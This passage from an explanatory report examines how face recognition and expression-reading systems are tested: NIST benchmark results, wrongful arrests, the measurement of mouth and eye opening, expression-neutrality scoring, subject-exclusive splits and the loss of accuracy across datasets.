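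In 2023 NIST divided the programme in two to clarify the scope and goals of the tests, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers recognizing who is in an image, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other properties of the image or the face. NIST's *FRTE/FATE/IREX Submission Form* lists four FATE projects: photo quality, age, attempts to fool the camera, and "morphs" that blend two people's faces into one. Expression reading would belong under FATE, but none of the four projects tests whether software can name an emotion.

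According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best one-to-one system on 30 March 2026 missed about 0.2% of same-person pairs of mugshots at a false match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* shows that the best systems in an earlier round, which had 146 entries, missed between 0.25% and 0.35%, with a false match rate ten times higher for mugshots. The 2026 system therefore makes fewer errors under a stricter condition. With visa photos and pictures from an unattended kiosk, the Federation reports, the same system missed about one in 30.

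Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the one-to-one test includes more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th for pairs of border photos missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier based in France, announced top placements in the latest one-to-many results. It placed first in every mugshot search, including one in a gallery of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). IDEMIA also reported over 40% fewer errors in visa searches than its 2025 submission made. Rankings and percentage reductions do not give the error rate itself. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in early 2025 the best system missed 0.05% of the people it should have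 found among 1.6 million mugshots, at an FPIR of 0.3%. In an older result for 12 million mugshots, from Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the best system missed 0.12% at the same FPIR.

The two tests use different photographs, which may explain why those search results look better than the one-in-500 result for single pairs, even though searching is harder. One of the one-to-one mugshot categories compares pictures taken at least 12 years apart.

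To show progress since 2017, Grother plots the miss rates of successive algorithms from Rank One Computing at an FMR of one in a million, and calls the result "broad durable gains". The Federation of American Scientists says the best error rates fell threefold for one-to-one comparisons and fivefold for mugshot searches between 2020 and 2025. It also says that errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years over several decades. If that pace held from 2017 to 2026, errors would have fallen about twentyfold.

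Progress on less controlled photographs is harder to measure. In NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, a contest that used such pictures, the winner missed 22% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in a thousand. More recently, Grother added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten current algorithms, using other pictures of himself. They ranked him first, with a high score, from pictures that included a full profile and a face in shadow, but failed or struggled with a few others. This is one person's example and not a measurement, but it fits his list of the remaining causes of error, which are very poor images, long gaps in time, children and injuries. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when their gallery photo was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

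### What happens outside the test

Participation is voluntary, and not every company takes part. The algorithms are prototypes, so a buyer can't be sure the product on sale contains the version NIST tested. According to Grother's slides, the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) warns that naming a product does not mean NIST recommends it. A company can advertise a first-place result, but NIST has not approved its product for any use.

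Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it does not hold images with every kind of defect, but replies that high rates of false matches, which differ between demographic groups, occur even with good portraits. This shows that good photographs don't hide the problem entirely, but not how large the problem is in practice. Grother shows two different people getting a high similarity score because one face was only 32 by 24 pixels, and the false match rate rising as heads turn away from the camera. An operator who sets the threshold using clear portraits can therefore get many more false matches from a security camera.

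Operators may also choose a threshold not intended for their purpose. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used Amazon's face-recognition software to compare members of the US Congress with a set of mugshots, and the software matched 28 members to other people. Amazon replied that the group had used the default threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a risky default and too little guidance made the product dangerous. Both points seem right, and no vendor test would have settled the dispute, because NIST sets its own thresholds.

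While test scores improved, police in the United States made wrongful arrests tied to face recognition. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented cases, most of them arrests of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after police ran a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and then steered the victim towards identifying him. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a search with a shadowed image from a shop's video. An employee of the shop's insurance company, who had seen only the video, picked him out of a set of photographs, and police did not check his alibi.

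The way police use searches makes these mistakes more likely. A search of millions of faces returns the people who look most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't among those millions. If a witness then picks one of the people returned, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software has already selected them for their resemblance. Review by a trained person also helps less than one might hope. Current software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, according to Grother's slides, and the Federation cites studies in which people failed to catch many of the software's errors. New York's police department requires a specialist unit to review matches and treats them only as leads, but its officers still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

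Shops have made similar mistakes without police involvement. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Staff followed customers, ordered some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC found that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it, had not enforced standards for image quality, and had not taught staff that a match could be wrong. In 2023 the FTC barred the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid also had no procedure for recording how often its alerts were false. A NIST score could not have told the company this, because the rate depended on its own cameras, gallery and customers.

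## Vendor tests of mouth and eye opening

NIST's evaluation of photo quality includes two facial movements, mouth and eye opening, although NIST does not test expression-reading systems. Its Specific Image Defect Detection test (SIDD) covers software that checks passport-style photos for faults such as blur, a turned head, a cluttered background, an open mouth or closed eyes. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality Assessment* (2024), NIST's specification for developers, explains that an open mouth lowers the similarity score between two photos of the same person, and that closed eyes make it harder to find and align the face. In *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, Yang (2025) gives the example of software that reports a mouth opening of 0.08 while someone is taking a passport photo and prompts them to close their mouth.

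The test works much like NIST's face-recognition tests, though developers must wait four months before submitting again. By August 2025 NIST had received 46 programs. Developers choose which of 24 measures to support, so not every program measures the mouth or the eyes. Those that do must work from a single photo of a stranger, as expression-reading systems often must.

### The gap between the lips

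NIST's measure of an open mouth is MouthOpen2:

MouthOpen2 = (largest gap between the lips) / (distance from the chin to the midpoint between the eyes)

MouthOpen2 is the gap between the bottom of the upper lip and the top of the lower lip, divided by the distance from the eyes to the chin. Dividing by this distance makes the result independent of the size of the photo. If a person's chin is 110 mm below their eyes and their lips are 9 mm apart, MouthOpen2 is about 0.08. A closed mouth gives zero.

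Until December 2023, NIST divided by the distance between the eyes instead. It then changed the measure to match a draft international standard, hence the "2". It had decided against dividing by lip thickness, partly because that might vary with age and ethnicity. No divisor avoids this problem completely. The same 9 mm gap scores 0.09 on a face where the chin is only 100 mm below the eyes.

According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025), NIST gets its reference values by measuring each photo by hand with image-editing software. Whether two photos show the same person has a definite answer, but a hand measurement always contains some error, so even flawless software would not match it exactly. The error can also be the same across a whole set of photos. In another part of the test, NIST found that its reference values for the up-and-down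 tilt of the head were ten degrees too low in a set of 7,145 photos, and corrected them in March 2024.

The mouth test uses 145 mugshots. For each photo, NIST takes the difference between the software's reading and the hand measurement, ignoring the sign, then averages the differences. The table shows how many programs had each average error in August 2025, for the mouth and for the eye measure explained below.

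| Average error | Programs, mouth | Programs, eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 1 |

On a face measuring 110 mm from chin to eyes, an error of 0.01 is about a millimetre. The best program, from Neurotechnology, has an error that rounds to 0.00, so it is usually within about half a millimetre of the human measurement. Software can therefore measure this movement well on strangers, at least in mugshots.

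NIST's error tables include no baseline, which makes the errors harder to judge. In NIST's plots, the hand-measured openings run from zero to not much more than 0.1, so even useless software could have a small average error. If half the mouths in a test were closed and the other half had an opening of 0.06, software that always reported zero would have an average error of 0.03, the same as three of the real programs. Yang and colleagues do, however, plot every program's readings against the true values.

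The number of photos also limits how well the test can detect rare mistakes. A program that made no serious mistake on 145 photos could still make one on up to about 2% of similar photos, at the usual 95% confidence level. Pairing the photos, as in a recognition test, would not help because someone has to measure each one by hand.

NIST published these results just after pausing the test. The test resumed on 8 September 2025, after NIST updated its computers and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*. Later results may come from different photos and so not be directly comparable with these.

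### The gap between the eyelids

EyesOpen2 is the opening of the less open eye, divided by the distance from the chin to the midpoint between the eyes. It is zero when either eye is closed. NIST tests it on 107 mugshots. Of the 25 programs that support it, 16 had an average error of 0.01 or 0.02.

The errors of 0.84 for the eyes and 0.08 for the mouth both came from the first submission by the Spanish company Mobbeel. The eye error is too large to come from misplaced eyelids, since true values rarely go much above 0.1. The program probably reported some other quantity, such as the probability that the eyes are open. Mobbeel's second submission had errors of 0.01 for the eyes and 0.02 for the mouth. A very bad first result can mean that the developer misread the specification.

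Eye opening is harder to interpret than mouth opening because of the neutral-reference problem. Most people rest with their lips together, so a tracker can take zero as the resting value of mouth opening for nearly everyone, but how open relaxed eyes are varies from person to person.

The movements are also small compared with the errors. Narrowing the eyes from 10 mm to 8 mm lowers EyesOpen2 by about 0.02, which is as large as the average error of eight of the programs. These programs could tell open eyes from closed ones but could not reliably detect a slight squint.

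### A correct measurement and a false sign

Yang and colleagues also compared the programs' readings between groups of men and women born in six regions: East Africa, West Africa, East Asia, South-East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe. They used photos from immigration applications, for which staff had asked each person to keep a neutral expression. Because they used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, they included only countries with little migration from other continents and left out, for example, France and the United States.

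Yang and colleagues plot the distribution of each program's readings for each group and treat identical distributions as the ideal. They don't compare the readings with hand measurements or give figures for the size of the differences, so the results don't provide an error rate for any group. They reason that because everyone followed the same instructions under the same conditions, a difference between groups can't come from the camera, the surroundings or people's behaviour. But it could come from the faces as well as the software.

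For example, suppose two women look at the camera with relaxed eyes. One woman's eyes are open 10 mm and the other's 7 mm, and both have 110 mm between chin and eyes. Software that measures perfectly reports ratios of 0.09 and 0.06. If an expression-reading system treats anything below 0.07 as narrowed eyes, it will label the second woman's resting face as a squint even though the measurement is correct, and may then score her as angry or suspicious.

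If relaxed eyes are on average less open in one group than in another, software that produces identical distributions for both must be measuring at least one group wrongly. Equal outputs are a sensible aim for a photo checker, which should not reject more people from one group than from another, but not for a measuring tool. To find out whether a program measures some groups less accurately, NIST would need to measure a sample of photos from each group by hand and compare the program's errors across groups.

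NIST's specification links to a news story about Richard Lee, a New Zealander of Asian descent. A passport system rejected his photo because it treated his open eyes as closed. The software may have placed his eyelids wrongly, which a developer would fix by improving the tracking. Or it may have measured them correctly but required a minimum eye opening wider than his, and the developer would need to change that minimum.

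One way to avoid the second mistake is to ignore most differences between open eyes. The draft standard that NIST summarised in 2024 turns an eye opening x into a score from 0 to 100:

eye score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(x − 0.02) / 0.01))

The woman with an eye opening of 0.09 scores 100, and the woman with an opening of 0.06 scores 98, so both would pass. An eye opening of 0.02 scores 50. A similar formula for the mouth gives 97 when it is closed, 88 at the opening of 0.08 in Yang's passport example, and 50 at 0.2. These formulas suit photo checking because they allow for differences in anatomy, but they also remove most of the information an expression-reading system needs. If the first woman narrowed her eyes from 0.09 to 0.06, her score would fall by only two points.

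### Scoring a neutral face

A person can frown or smile with their eyes open and their mouth closed, so passport photos also need a check for a neutral expression. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025), the international standard for measuring the quality of face photos, includes a measure of "expression neutrality". Software that claims to meet the standard for identity documents must compute this measure, but it is optional for enrolling people in a recognition system or recognising them on the spot.

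The standard's reference software, Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), is free to use. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has led the project since 2020, according to eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border databases. To measure mouth opening, OFIQ locates landmarks on the lips and calculates the same ratio as MouthOpen2 (Busch, *Face Image Quality Assessment*, 2024). In NIST's test, OFIQ's mouth and eye measures each had an average error of 0.01.

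OFIQ's neutrality score, its closest measure to expression reading, has no result in NIST's test. BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* explains that the project submitted only the measures NIST covers. NIST leaves out expression neutrality because it has no agreed quantitative definition and because NIST does not have photos with detailed expression codes, such as FACS, to check the scores against.

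In *Efficient Expression Neutrality Estimation with Application to Face Recognition Utility Prediction*, Grimmer, Veldhuis and Busch (2024) describe how such a score works. They built several versions for the draft standard, and the one in OFIQ may differ in detail. They started from two small neural networks that other researchers had trained to recognise eight expressions. For each photo, they took the numbers that a network computes just before it chooses an expression, 1,280 from one network and 1,408 from the other. They then trained a classifier to decide from these numbers whether the face is neutral. The score is the classifier's confidence that the face is neutral.

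Grimmer and colleagues trained the classifiers on about 9,600 photos from seven datasets, half of them neutral. They adjusted the settings by checking results on people who were not in the training part. The final test used 621 photos of 61 people. According to their list of datasets, 52 of them showed only emotional expressions, so all the neutral photos came from the other nine. Nine people are far too few to show how often the software mistakes a naturally low brow or a downturned mouth for an expression.

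Grimmer and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier. Random forests and AdaBoost were clearly better at telling neutral faces from the rest, but a support vector machine was better at picking out photos that a face-recognition system would fail to match. The support vector machine tended to reject surprised and disgusted faces first, whereas the other two mostly rejected happy ones. The researchers point out that recognition systems are trained on web photos, in which many people smile, so smiling does little to reduce the systems' accuracy. A neutrality score can therefore be useful in a passport office even if it often misjudges whether a face is neutral.

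In *OFIQ Evaluation*, Gentric (2024) concluded that OFIQ's neutrality score is biased against women. He tested version 1.0.0 for IDEMIA, which competes in NIST's test with its own software. He used eight sets of about 10,000 photos each, including passport photos, live photos from airport and seaport gates, and mugshots. For each measure, he set the threshold so that OFIQ would reject 1% of the men, then counted how many women it would reject.

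Gentric had no record of anyone's true expression, and he used software to estimate each person's sex. He argues that a difference found in all the sets must come from the algorithm, but it could also come from the people photographed. If women smile slightly more than men in front of every kind of camera, a perfectly accurate score would lead to more rejections of women in every set. The same would happen if OFIQ scored some women's resting faces as expressions. Gentric's comparison can't separate these two explanations, but a few thousand photos with FACS codes could.

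### Expressions that the tests do not cover

MouthOpen2 and EyesOpen2 measure only a small part of what a face can do. A closed-mouth smile scores zero on MouthOpen2, and neither measure captures a raised or lowered brow. FACS has separate codes for parting the lips, dropping the jaw and stretching the mouth wide, but MouthOpen2 combines them in one distance, so a yawn, a shout and a look of surprise could all score 0.2. Most everyday expressions combine several movements, but NIST scores the mouth and the eyes separately, on different sets of photos.

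Both the NIST test and the ISO standard deal with still images. A frame of a driver with closed eyes gives an EyesOpen2 of zero whether the driver is blinking or asleep. Software can apply the same calculation to every frame of a video, as ISO notes, but neither body tests whether it gets the timing of a movement right. The photos are also easier to analyze than video from a car or laptop, because people in mugshots usually face the camera and hold still.

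NIST also has no ground truth for what the people in the photos felt, so a good result for MouthOpen2 supports a claim about measuring one movement but not about feelings.

NIST could extend the method to other movements, but smiles and frowns don't have a natural zero point like closed lips, so a tester would need a neutral photo of each person for comparison. Testers could use the visa photos from NIST's recognition tests if the people in them had followed the instruction to look neutral. Someone would still have to code the expressions in the same people's border photos by hand.

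## Testing on people and datasets the system has not seen

NIST withholds its test photographs from developers, but researchers who build expression-reading systems usually train on part of one public dataset and test on the rest. They therefore have to make sure themselves that no person appears in both parts.

### Recognising the person instead of the movement

*On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines software that recognises ten rescue gestures in drone video. Its two developers reported accuracy above 99%. Their data came from six people, and they randomly put 90% of the samples in the training set and 10% in the test set, so the same people were almost certainly in both. Varga did not rerun the test with separate people, so the software's accuracy on new people is unknown. Leakage between training and test data is common.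 A review that Varga cites found some form of it in at least 294 papers across 17 fields.

A network can score well on an expression test by recognising people it saw in training. Suppose a training set has 400 frames of a bearded man, and his brows are lowered (AU4) in 300 of them. The network can reduce its training error by learning to recognise him and predicting AU4 whenever he appears. If the test set contains other frames of him, that prediction will be right about 75% of the time, even though the network ignores his brows. It will be wrong for a stranger with a similar beard whose brows are relaxed.

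In a subject-exclusive split, nobody appears in both the training and test data, so familiarity with a person's face cannot raise the score. Researchers usually divide the people into several groups, called folds. They train on all but one fold, test on the remaining one, repeat until every fold has served as the test, and average the results.

The split does not stop the network from learning who people are during training. Ning, Salah and Onal Ertugrul (2024), in *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding*, measured how much it learns on BP4D, which has about 140,000 hand-coded video frames of only 41 people, or about 3,400 each. They trained a network to detect action units without telling it who was in each frame. They then froze the network and trained one simple extra layer to identify the person from the network's internal numbers.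 This layer identified the right person in 83% of test images, compared with 2.4% for guessing.

Ning and colleagues then used identity-adversarial training to remove this information. They added a second output that tries to name the person, and trained the shared part of the network to minimise

(action-unit error) − λ × (identity error)

The minus sign means the shared part is trained to make the person hard to identify, while the second output is still trained to identify them. λ sets the strength of this effect. An earlier study had used values of 0.08 or less. In Ning and colleagues' comparison on one fold of BP4D, a λ of 0.02 raised F1 from 0.683 to 0.686, and a λ of 2 raised it to 0.696.

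After this training, the extra layer could identify only 27.9% of people. That is still far above chance, and Ning and colleagues suspect that the layer uses clues outside the face. Average F1 rose only slightly, from 0.666 to 0.671 on BP4D, from 0.662 to 0.668 on BP4D+ and from 0.687 to 0.701 on DISFA. One explanation is that the network held a lot of information about identity but made little use of it when detecting action units. The 83% result shows that the information was there, but does not measure how much the action-unit scores depended on it.

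### Which datasets keep people apart

Researchers can make a subject-exclusive split only if the dataset records who is in each image.

| Dataset | Source of images | People | Can a tester separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | lab video | 41 | yes |
| BP4D+ | lab video | 140 | yes |
| DISFA | lab video | 27 | yes |
| CK+ | lab video | 123 | yes |
| Oulu-CASIA | lab video | 80 | yes |
| KDEF | lab photos | 70 | yes |
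| JAFFE | lab photos | 10 | yes |
| AffectNet | web | unknown | no |
| RAF-DB | web | unknown | no |
| FER-2013 | web | unknown | no |
| ExpW | web | unknown | no |

Subject-exclusive folds, which have no people in common, are standard practice for the action-unit datasets BP4D, BP4D+ and DISFA. Practice varies for the lab datasets with emotion labels. *Learning Expressionlets via Universal Manifold Model for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2015) left out one person at a time on CK+, which took 118 rounds, and used ten subject-exclusive folds on Oulu-CASIA. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* that studies divide the data differently, so their published scores are hard to compare.

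The large web datasets that most emotion classifiers now train on can't guarantee that the people in the test photos are absent from the training photos. Ning and colleagues argue that these datasets contain too many people for a network to benefit from memorising them. That is probably true of most faces, though web searches may return many pictures of the same celebrities. Gaya-Morey and colleagues add that AffectNet, RAF-DB, FER-2013 and ExpW may share pictures because their makers drew on common sources. So a system trained on one of these datasets and tested on another may already have seen some of the test photos.

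### How much depends on who is in the test

Even with a proper subject-exclusive split, the score depends on which people land in which fold. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured this on BP4D+ in *Beyond the Fold*. They randomly divided the dataset's 140 people into three folds four times, and trained and tested the same network on each division, changing only the assignment of people to folds. They then calculated a 95% margin for each action unit as 1.96 times the standard deviation of its scores across the folds.

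The table gives results for six of the twelve action units. AUC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random frame with the movement than to a random frame without it, so it does not depend on a threshold.

| Action unit | Frames showing it, by fold | Mean F1 | Lowest and highest F1 | F1 margin | AUC margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU6, cheek raised | 45–54% | 0.86 | 0.84–0.88 | ±0.02 | ±0.01 |
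| AU12, lip corners up | 53–63% | 0.89 | 0.87–0.92 | ±0.03 | ±0.02 |
| AU17, chin raised | 10–16% | 0.50 | 0.46–0.55 | ±0.06 | ±0.02 |
| AU1, inner brow raised | 7–12% | 0.45 | 0.34–0.53 | ±0.11 | ±0.04 |
| AU4, brow lowered | 3–9% | 0.33 | 0.26–0.43 | ±0.12 | ±0.06 |
| AU24, lips pressed | 3–6% | 0.21 | 0.10–0.32 | ±0.16 | ±0.07 |

Smiles and raised cheeks are common in the videos, and their scores vary little with who is in the test fold, but the score for pressed lips can triple. Averaged over all twelve action units, the margin is ±0.065 for F1 and ±0.034 for AUC. F1 varies more partly because it depends on how common a movement is in the test fold. Two other networks were about as unstable, so the cause is mainly the data. With five folds instead of three, each test fold has fewer people, and the average F1 margin grows to ±0.099.

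Hinduja and colleagues compare this margin with the spread of average F1 scores among 17 methods published between 2021 and 2026. The scores run from 0.627 to 0.668, a range of 0.041, which is smaller than the margin. They conclude that much of the ranking can't be distinguished from luck in how people were assigned, but they accept that the improvement over early neural networks, which scored in the mid-0.50s, is real.

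The comparison is somewhat too harsh. The ±0.065 is the average margin for one action unit in one fold, whereas a published score averages over twelve action units and every fold, which reduces the random variation. If the twelve action units varied independently, the margins in Hinduja and colleagues' results would imply about ±0.023 for the average F1 of a single fold. The units probably don't vary independently, so the true margin for one fold should lie between ±0.023 and ±0.065, and averaging over folds would lower it further. Methods tested on identical folds also share some of the same random variation.

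The list of 17 also seems to mix two datasets, which would make its scores even harder to compare. Eight of the scores it presents as BP4D+ results are identical to those Ning and colleagues list for the same methods on the smaller BP4D. The three best methods differ by only 0.002, which is too little to show that any of them is better than the others.

Testing on more people would make the scores steadier, but expression datasets include far fewer people than NIST's. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list 28 emotion datasets, and the 22 with a known number of people total about 2,400. NIST's 2019 search test had 12.3 million people, roughly 5,000 times as many. The web datasets may include many more than 2,400 people, but nobody has counted them.

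The random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so cutting the margin for pressed lips from ±0.16 to ±0.016 would take about 14,000 people, a hundred times as many as BP4D+ has. Hand-coding one minute of video for each of them would take about 23,000 hours at Rosenberg's average speed. A tester could avoid most of that work by coding only a few frames per person.

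### Holding out a whole dataset

People in one dataset usually sit in the same room, in front of the same cameras, doing the same tasks. A subject-exclusive split therefore tests new people in familiar conditions. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, which is closer to NIST's practice, researchers train the system on several datasets and test it on another.

Hinduja and colleagues tested a network on datasets it had not seen. They used five datasets that have action-unit codes: BP4D, BP4D+, DISFA, GFT (people in a group task) and UNBC (people with shoulder pain). They held out each in turn and kept the decision threshold at 0.5. The first five columns of numbers below give F1 on the held-out dataset. The last two give the average change in F1 and AUC between the datasets the network trained on and the held-out one. A dash means that the dataset has no codes for that movement.

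| Action unit | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC | Change in F1 | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU1, inner brow raised | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.22 | – | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| AU4, brow lowered | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| AU6, cheek raised | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.42 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| AU7, eyelids tightened | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | 0.56 | 0.22 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
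| AU10, upper lip raised | 0.85 | 0.89 | – | 0.53 | 0.04 | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| AU12, lip corners up | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.49 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| AU14, cheek dimpled | 0.69 | 0.67 | – | 0.08 | – | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| AU24, lips pressed | 0.24 | 0.33 | – | 0.15 | – | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Over all twelve action units, F1 fell by 0.19 on average and AUC by only 0.03. On the shoulder-pain videos, for example, the network's F1 for raised cheeks was 0.42, but its AUC was 0.84. It still usually scored frames with raised cheeks higher than frames without them, but the threshold of 0.5 no longer separated the two well. Much of what the network had learned about movement therefore carried over to the new dataset. However, an operator who installed such software somewhere new without adjusting the threshold would get poor F1 scores.

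The results also depend on how much the held-out dataset differs from the training data. On BP4D+, the average F1 was 0.57 and the average AUC 0.83. A simpler version of the network, trained on other people from BP4D+, scored 0.60 and 0.87, so leaving the dataset out seems to have lowered the scores only slightly. But BP4D+ is an extension of BP4D, which was in the training data. GFT has no such link to the training data, and when it was held out, the average F1 was only 0.33.

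Hinduja and colleagues note that they tested only one model in this part of the study, so it can't show whether better systems would lose less performance. They add that five datasets don't cover the variety of real settings. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes the chance involved in splitting the data, but it introduces chance through the choice of datasets.

### Emotion labels across datasets

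Emotion labels also lose accuracy across datasets. Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) provide the most systematic evidence in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*. They trained a standard network on each of twelve datasets, six from labs and six from the web, films or online video, and tested every network on all twelve. They also trained on eleven datasets together and tested on the twelfth. All the datasets had the same seven labels, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

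| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on one other dataset (average) | Trained on all eleven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 90.9% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| GEMEP | 83.1% | 23.0% | 34.6% |
| CK+ | 90.9% | 62.5% | 88.6% |
| Oulu-CASIA | 65.4% | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| KDEF | 89.8% | 52.5% | 83.9% |
| IASLab | 91.2% | 48.0% | 80.4% |
| EmotioNet | 89.1% | 61.9% | 82.5% |
| SFEW | 45.7% | 31.0% | 54.7% |
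| RAF-DB | 85.3% | 47.0% | 78.6% |
| Aff-Wild2 | 58.5% | 32.8% | 60.3% |
| FER-2013 | 70.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% |
| AffectNet | 55.8% | 33.6% | 48.6% |
| Average | 76.4% | 42.0% | 65.6% |

A network trained on one dataset and tested on another was wrong more than half the time. Training on eleven datasets recovered most of the lost accuracy, and for SFEW and Aff-Wild2 it worked better than training on the same dataset used for testing.

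Some of the scores in the first column may be too high. Suresh and colleagues split the lab datasets themselves, using 80% of the images for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. If they divided images rather than people, the network had already seen many of the test faces. That might explain part of the large drop for JAFFE, which has photos of only ten women. The JAFFE test set also had only 22 photos, so each one counts for about 4.5 percentage points.

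Gaya-Morey and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 24 datasets with two newer networks, and measured F1. Networks trained on RaFD, a set of posed studio portraits, scored 0.98 on RaFD but averaged 0.45 on the other 23 datasets. Networks trained on AffectNet scored 0.56 on AffectNet and averaged 0.61 on the others, the highest average for any training set. So a high score on a tidy dataset is a poor guide to how a system will do on other datasets.

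Later studies tested stronger methods. In *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (2024), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared four existing methods with their own, CAFE. CAFE takes a fixed description of each face from CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, and trains a filter to pick out the parts that concern expression. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026), Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat retrained three leading systems at Warsaw University of Technology and tested each on three web datasets. All these studies include the RAF-DB and AffectNet datasets, so their results can be compared.

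| System | Study | Tested on RAF-DB, trained on RAF-DB | Tested on RAF-DB, trained on AffectNet | Tested on AffectNet, trained on AffectNet | Tested on AffectNet, trained on RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Suresh and colleagues | 85% | 80% | 56% | 45% |
| EAC | Zhang and colleagues | 90% | 66% | 65% | 44% |
| CAFE | Zhang and colleagues | 89% | 73% | 65% | 46% |
| DAN | Jamróz and colleagues | 76% | 65% | 62% | 40% |
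| DMUE | Jamróz and colleagues | 80% | 62% | 62% | 45% |
| POSTER++ | Jamróz and colleagues | 92% | 75% | 67% | 49% |

The specialised systems do better than the plain ResNet-50 when trained and tested on AffectNet, but every system scores between 40% and 49% when trained on RAF-DB and tested on AffectNet. In the opposite direction, the oldest and simplest network scores highest, at 80%. Differences in how the researchers prepared the data may explain some of this.

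The table also shows how a vendor could make a system look robust. After training on AffectNet, POSTER++ scores higher on RAF-DB (75%) than on AffectNet itself (67%), because RAF-DB is an easier test. The fair comparison is with the 92% it scores on RAF-DB after training on RAF-DB.

Results on other datasets vary even more. After training on RAF-DB, EAC scored 54% on FERPlus, 43% on SFEW 2.0 and 37% on MMA, while CAFE scored 73%, 53% and 57% on the same three datasets. Jamróz and colleagues' worst result was 37%, for DAN trained on RAF-DB and tested on ExpW. POSTER++ scored 73% on ExpW when trained on it, 54% when trained on AffectNet and 52% when trained on RAF-DB. Jamróz and colleagues attribute much of the loss to labelling, because each dataset's makers decided separately which faces to call fearful or surprised, for example. If they are right, some of the counted errors are disagreements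 between human labellers.

Most of these datasets contain posed faces or pictures that people chose to put online. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026), from University College London, instead tested a commercial system on spontaneous expressions. The system, AFFDEX 1.0, came from Smart Eye's subsidiary Affectiva and was trained on many videos of people watching emotional clips. The test used 250 videos, mostly of people watching films chosen to provoke an emotion. BINED, BP4D, DISFA, EB+ and Emognition each supplied ten videos for each of five emotions.

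AFFDEX picked the right emotion for 34.4% of the videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 30% on DISFA, 32% on BINED, 34% on both BP4D and EB+, and 42% on Emognition. With only 50 videos from each dataset, those differences could be due to chance. Accuracy varied much more by emotion. AFFDEX was right for 94% of the happy videos, 24% each of the surprised and disgusted ones, 16% of the fearful ones and 14% of the sad ones.

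The high score for happiness is less impressive because AFFDEX also gave that label to 42.5% of the videos that showed another emotion. Only about a third of its "happiness" labels were correct. The researchers found that its happiness score depended mostly on AU12, the raised lip corners. People often smile at a disgusting or startling film, so AFFDEX may have measured many of these smiles correctly and erred only in inferring happiness from them. The researchers also averaged each emotion's score over the whole video, which could last up to two minutes, so a brief look of fear could easily be lost in the average. Accuracy on emotion labels can't separate these causes, which is a reason to test action units as well.

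Suresh and colleagues also tested commercial emotion services from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. On average, the services scored about 25 points below the network trained on the dataset being tested. Microsoft withdrew its service in June 2022, before the researchers had results for all twelve datasets.

### Larger pretrained models

Some evidence supports the view that these losses come from small networks and small datasets, and that large models with broad prior training will remove them. CAFE, which relies on CLIP, beat the four other methods on nearly every unseen dataset, sometimes by almost 20 points. Suresh and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training images was associated with about 10 points more accuracy on unseen datasets.

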